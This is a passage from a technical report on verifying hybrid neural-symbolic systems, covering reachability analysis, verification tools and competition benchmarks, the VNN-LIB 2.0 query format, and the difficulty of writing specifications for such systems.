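Both papers give specialists' opinions, and neither counts publications. This report's rough count of instances in the 2026 verification competition uses the benchmark descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected. None of the 3,373 instances in the main track has a network that identifies concepts and passes them to rules. Ninety-two instances, or 2.7%, combine a network with a model of how a physical system moves, and another 69 contain the equations of a power grid.

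### What counts as hybrid

Narrowly defined, a hybrid system combines a neural network with explicit rules or logic. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly limits "symbolic" to explicit symbol manipulation.

Chiatti and colleagues define the field much more broadly. They include AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, in which a neural network proposes steps and the proof assistant Lean checks them. Unless Lean has a bug, it accepts no false proof, however poor the network is. They also include networks built to obey a physical law, for example so that rotating the input always rotates the output in the same way. Strong guarantees are fairly common under this definition, although a built-in law helps only if it applies.

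The Safe and Trusted AI research programme calls agents neuro-symbolic if their behaviour combines laws of motion with learned perception or control. Control engineers have verified single neural controllers for years, but the programme describes the verification of several interacting agents as largely unexplored.

Guarantees for hybrid systems usually come from reachability analysis. It starts from a set of possible states of a machine, such as ranges of distance and speed, and computes every command the network could give in those states. The equations of motion then give every state that could follow, and the process repeats for as many steps as required. If none of the resulting sets contains a crash, the machine can't crash within that time, provided the equations are right.

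Loose bounds can grow at every step. Suppose a machine is between 1 and 2 metres from its target, and at distance x the network commands a move of −x/2. The true range of distances halves in width at each step, so after ten steps it is about a millimetre wide. A verifier that bounds the command separately from the distance computes a command between −1 and −0.5, and therefore a new distance between 0 and 1.5 metres. This computed range is 50% wider than the starting range, and if it keeps growing at that rate, it is about 58 metres wide after ten steps.

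NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, avoids much of this by tracking how the command depends on the state. It uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow any linear inequalities to limit the coefficients. Zheng and colleagues cite researchers who used star sets to verify an emergency braking system whose controller had learned by trial and error.

Verisig, another tool, handles networks that use the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) instead of ReLU. The function g(t) = σ(tz) satisfies the differential equation g′ = z · g · (1 − g), so the whole network can be rewritten as a set of differential equations. An existing program for physical systems can then analyse the network and the machine together. ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying systems that combine continuous motion and discrete switching, has a category for neural controllers.

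The competition for neural network verifiers now includes related problems. In its cersyve benchmark, a network has learned a safety certificate, a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier must show that no marked state breaks the safety constraint and that the controller keeps the system in marked states once it is in one. For the vehicle near a wall, the inequality d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 played the same role, but a person wrote it. The network file in cersyve also contains the controller and the equations of motion, so an ordinary verifier can process it.

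Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a drone. It replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the learned dynamics, and extending it to the drone would require a bound on how much the learned dynamics differ from the drone's.

Engineers can also leave the learned controller unverified. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when it can no longer establish that the learned one is safe. Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers often have to set the switching threshold by testing, which does not provide a formal guarantee.

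This work shows that guarantees are not always scarce when a network is combined with an explicit model. It is less useful for a system that has to recognise a red light, because the controllers usually receive numbers such as distance and speed. The meaning of these numbers is clear, so reasoning shortcuts don't arise. If a camera supplies the state, the proof also needs a model of the images the camera would produce. The competition benchmark LinearizeNN uses an image generator for this. Two of the generator's inputs give an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, and two more represent everything else that can vary in the image.

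DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has also funded work on the subject through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme. Ladner and colleagues list ANSR among the sponsors of the research behind the 2026 competition, but do not say what it paid for. The competition's main track still has no benchmark in which rules operate on concepts. Guarantees are therefore still scarce, at least for systems in which a network recognises concepts and logic derives the answer from them.

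### Beliefs and communities

Guarantees for hybrid systems may be scarce partly because people believe the logic already makes these systems safe. Chiatti and colleagues promote the field partly on the grounds that sound reasoning allows verifiable constraints on a model's outputs. But Zheng and colleagues state that a symbolic layer is not correct just because it is symbolic, and Marra and colleagues make the same point about shields.

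Leading researchers therefore don't hold this belief in 2026. A weaker version is more plausible, though only a guess. A team whose output layer is guaranteed to follow its rules already has a theorem to publish, so it has less reason to attempt a harder one about perception.

The evidence that the research communities are separate is somewhat better. Chiatti and colleagues report that industry developed its modular systems largely without academic neurosymbolic research. They also name no verifiers in their own paragraph on neural network verification.

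Several people work on both sides, however. Taylor Johnson helps to develop NNV and organise the competition, and he co-wrote the agenda with Zheng. Daniel Neider co-wrote both that agenda and the 2022 paper on specification networks. Matthew Daggitt worked on Vehicle and on the new standard language for verification queries. Separation may have slowed progress, but specialists on both sides know about the problem.

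### Computational hardness

Finding the worst case of a probabilistic rule is NP^#P-hard, which is probably harder than verifying a network alone. But verifying a network alone is already NP-complete, and the best verifier still settled 94% of the competition's main-track instances. In the digit-sum experiments by Manginas and colleagues, interval bounds on the logic, which take little compute, verified almost as many cases as exact bounds.

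Marra and colleagues reject the general claim that symbolic methods cannot scale, pointing to algorithms that can stop early and still return proven bounds. Suppose a program has examined combinations of concepts with a total probability of 0.7, and the ones that satisfy the rules account for 0.6 of that 0.7. The probability that the rules hold is then between 0.6 and 0.9, because the unexamined combinations can add at most 0.3. This proves that it exceeds one half. Such bounds apply to a single input, so a robustness certificate would still have to extend them to a whole perturbation set.

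Hardness explains the shortage of statistical guarantees even less well. Testing a system's answers on held-out data requires only that the system can run, and constructing a conformal set of answers requires little more.

### Formats and benchmarks

Most verifiers read a network from an ONNX file and the property to check from a file written in the VNN-LIB language. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticised the two formats because they could refer to only one network. To check a property involving both a detector and a driving network, users had to merge the two networks first.

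Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not what runs in the deployed system. Merging also prevents a solver from sharing bounds between copies of the same network. Version 2.0 has the same logical operators as version 1.0, "and" and "or", so they were not the main problem.

Some benchmark designers changed their systems to fit the verification tools. In one learned database index, a network chose which of several other networks to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle this switch, so the designers trained a single larger network instead, which removed the explicit structure that made the original partly hybrid. In the power-grid benchmark, the designers built the grid's equations into the network because VNN-LIB had no sine or cosine.

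Version 2.0, released in 2026, lets users declare several networks in one query, each with several inputs and outputs, and refer to values inside them. Users can also state that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights, as they might after retraining. Every value has a type, which can be a specific floating-point format or "real". The type "real" explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues gave every query a precise mathematical meaning and formalised the standard in the proof assistant Agda.

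The driving rule from the earlier example now fits into one query. With the probabilities r and c from the detector, and a and b from the network that accelerates or brakes, the query asks whether any image in the perturbation set yields

b + a(1 − r)(1 − c) ≤ 0.5

If a sound solver proves that there is none, the rules hold with a probability above one half throughout the set.

The new language is still awkward for hybrid systems. Each network's input is declared separately, and only single numbers can be compared, so stating that both networks receive the same dashcam frame would take 230,400 equations, one for each number in the frame. A query also can't name an intermediate result and reuse it, so a large circuit of rules may become much longer when written out. Finally, a query can express only that a suitable input exists, which still rules out the "for every … there is …" statements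 that Vehicle had to exclude.

Adoption has been quick. All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track came in both versions, and four in the extended track came only in version 2.0. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

The old format made work on hybrid systems inconvenient but didn't prevent it. In 2022, Xie and colleagues modified Marabou to check properties of two networks together, and in 2025, Manginas and colleagues put networks and rules into a single ONNX file. Statistical results don't use the format, so it can't explain the lack of them either.

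The lack of benchmarks is probably both a cause and a result of the shortage of guarantees. A benchmark enters the competition's main track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and a team has little reason to vote for systems that its tool can't process. Suitable tasks exist, such as digit sums, which have been a standard test of hybrid learning since 2018, but someone would still have to publish trained networks with their rules, perturbation sets and time limits. Zheng and colleagues leave extending the two competitions to richer systems as a goal for future research.

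### Labels and specifications

When training data label the answers but not the concepts, a model can have low answer risk but high concept risk. In an extreme example from Marra and colleagues, a network receives three images of digits and is trained only to make the first two digits add up to the third. It can always satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

Missing labels are a good explanation for the lack of guarantees about concepts, although a hundred labels are enough for a rough bound. The lack of certificates for answers must have another cause, because those certificates need no concept labels.

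The lack of an agreed specification is probably a bigger reason. Researchers working on ordinary networks could start from a standard one, which requires the network to give the same answer for every input within distance ε of a given input. This specification applies to any classifier, requires no knowledge of the application domain, and lets teams compare their results as percentages.

The target of a guarantee is less obvious for hybrid systems. A certificate can cover the answer, the concepts behind it, or the probability that the rules hold, and a system can meet one of these guarantees while failing another. Papers that choose different targets are hard to compare.

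A hybrid system's written rules are only part of its specification. A rule about pedestrians, for example, doesn't define what a pedestrian looks like. Zheng and colleagues argue that the interface between a network and its rules should also specify units, coordinates, how long a reading remains valid, and what the network outputs when its prediction is uncertain. The rules may also be vague. "Maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone states the conditions in which it applies.

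Language models can help draft specifications. TARGET, a system that Zheng and colleagues describe, translates traffic regulations into a small formal language, checks that the result is valid in that language, and generates driving tests from it. This check can catch a malformed rule but not a well-formed one that omits an exception, so someone still has to compare the formal rule with the regulation.
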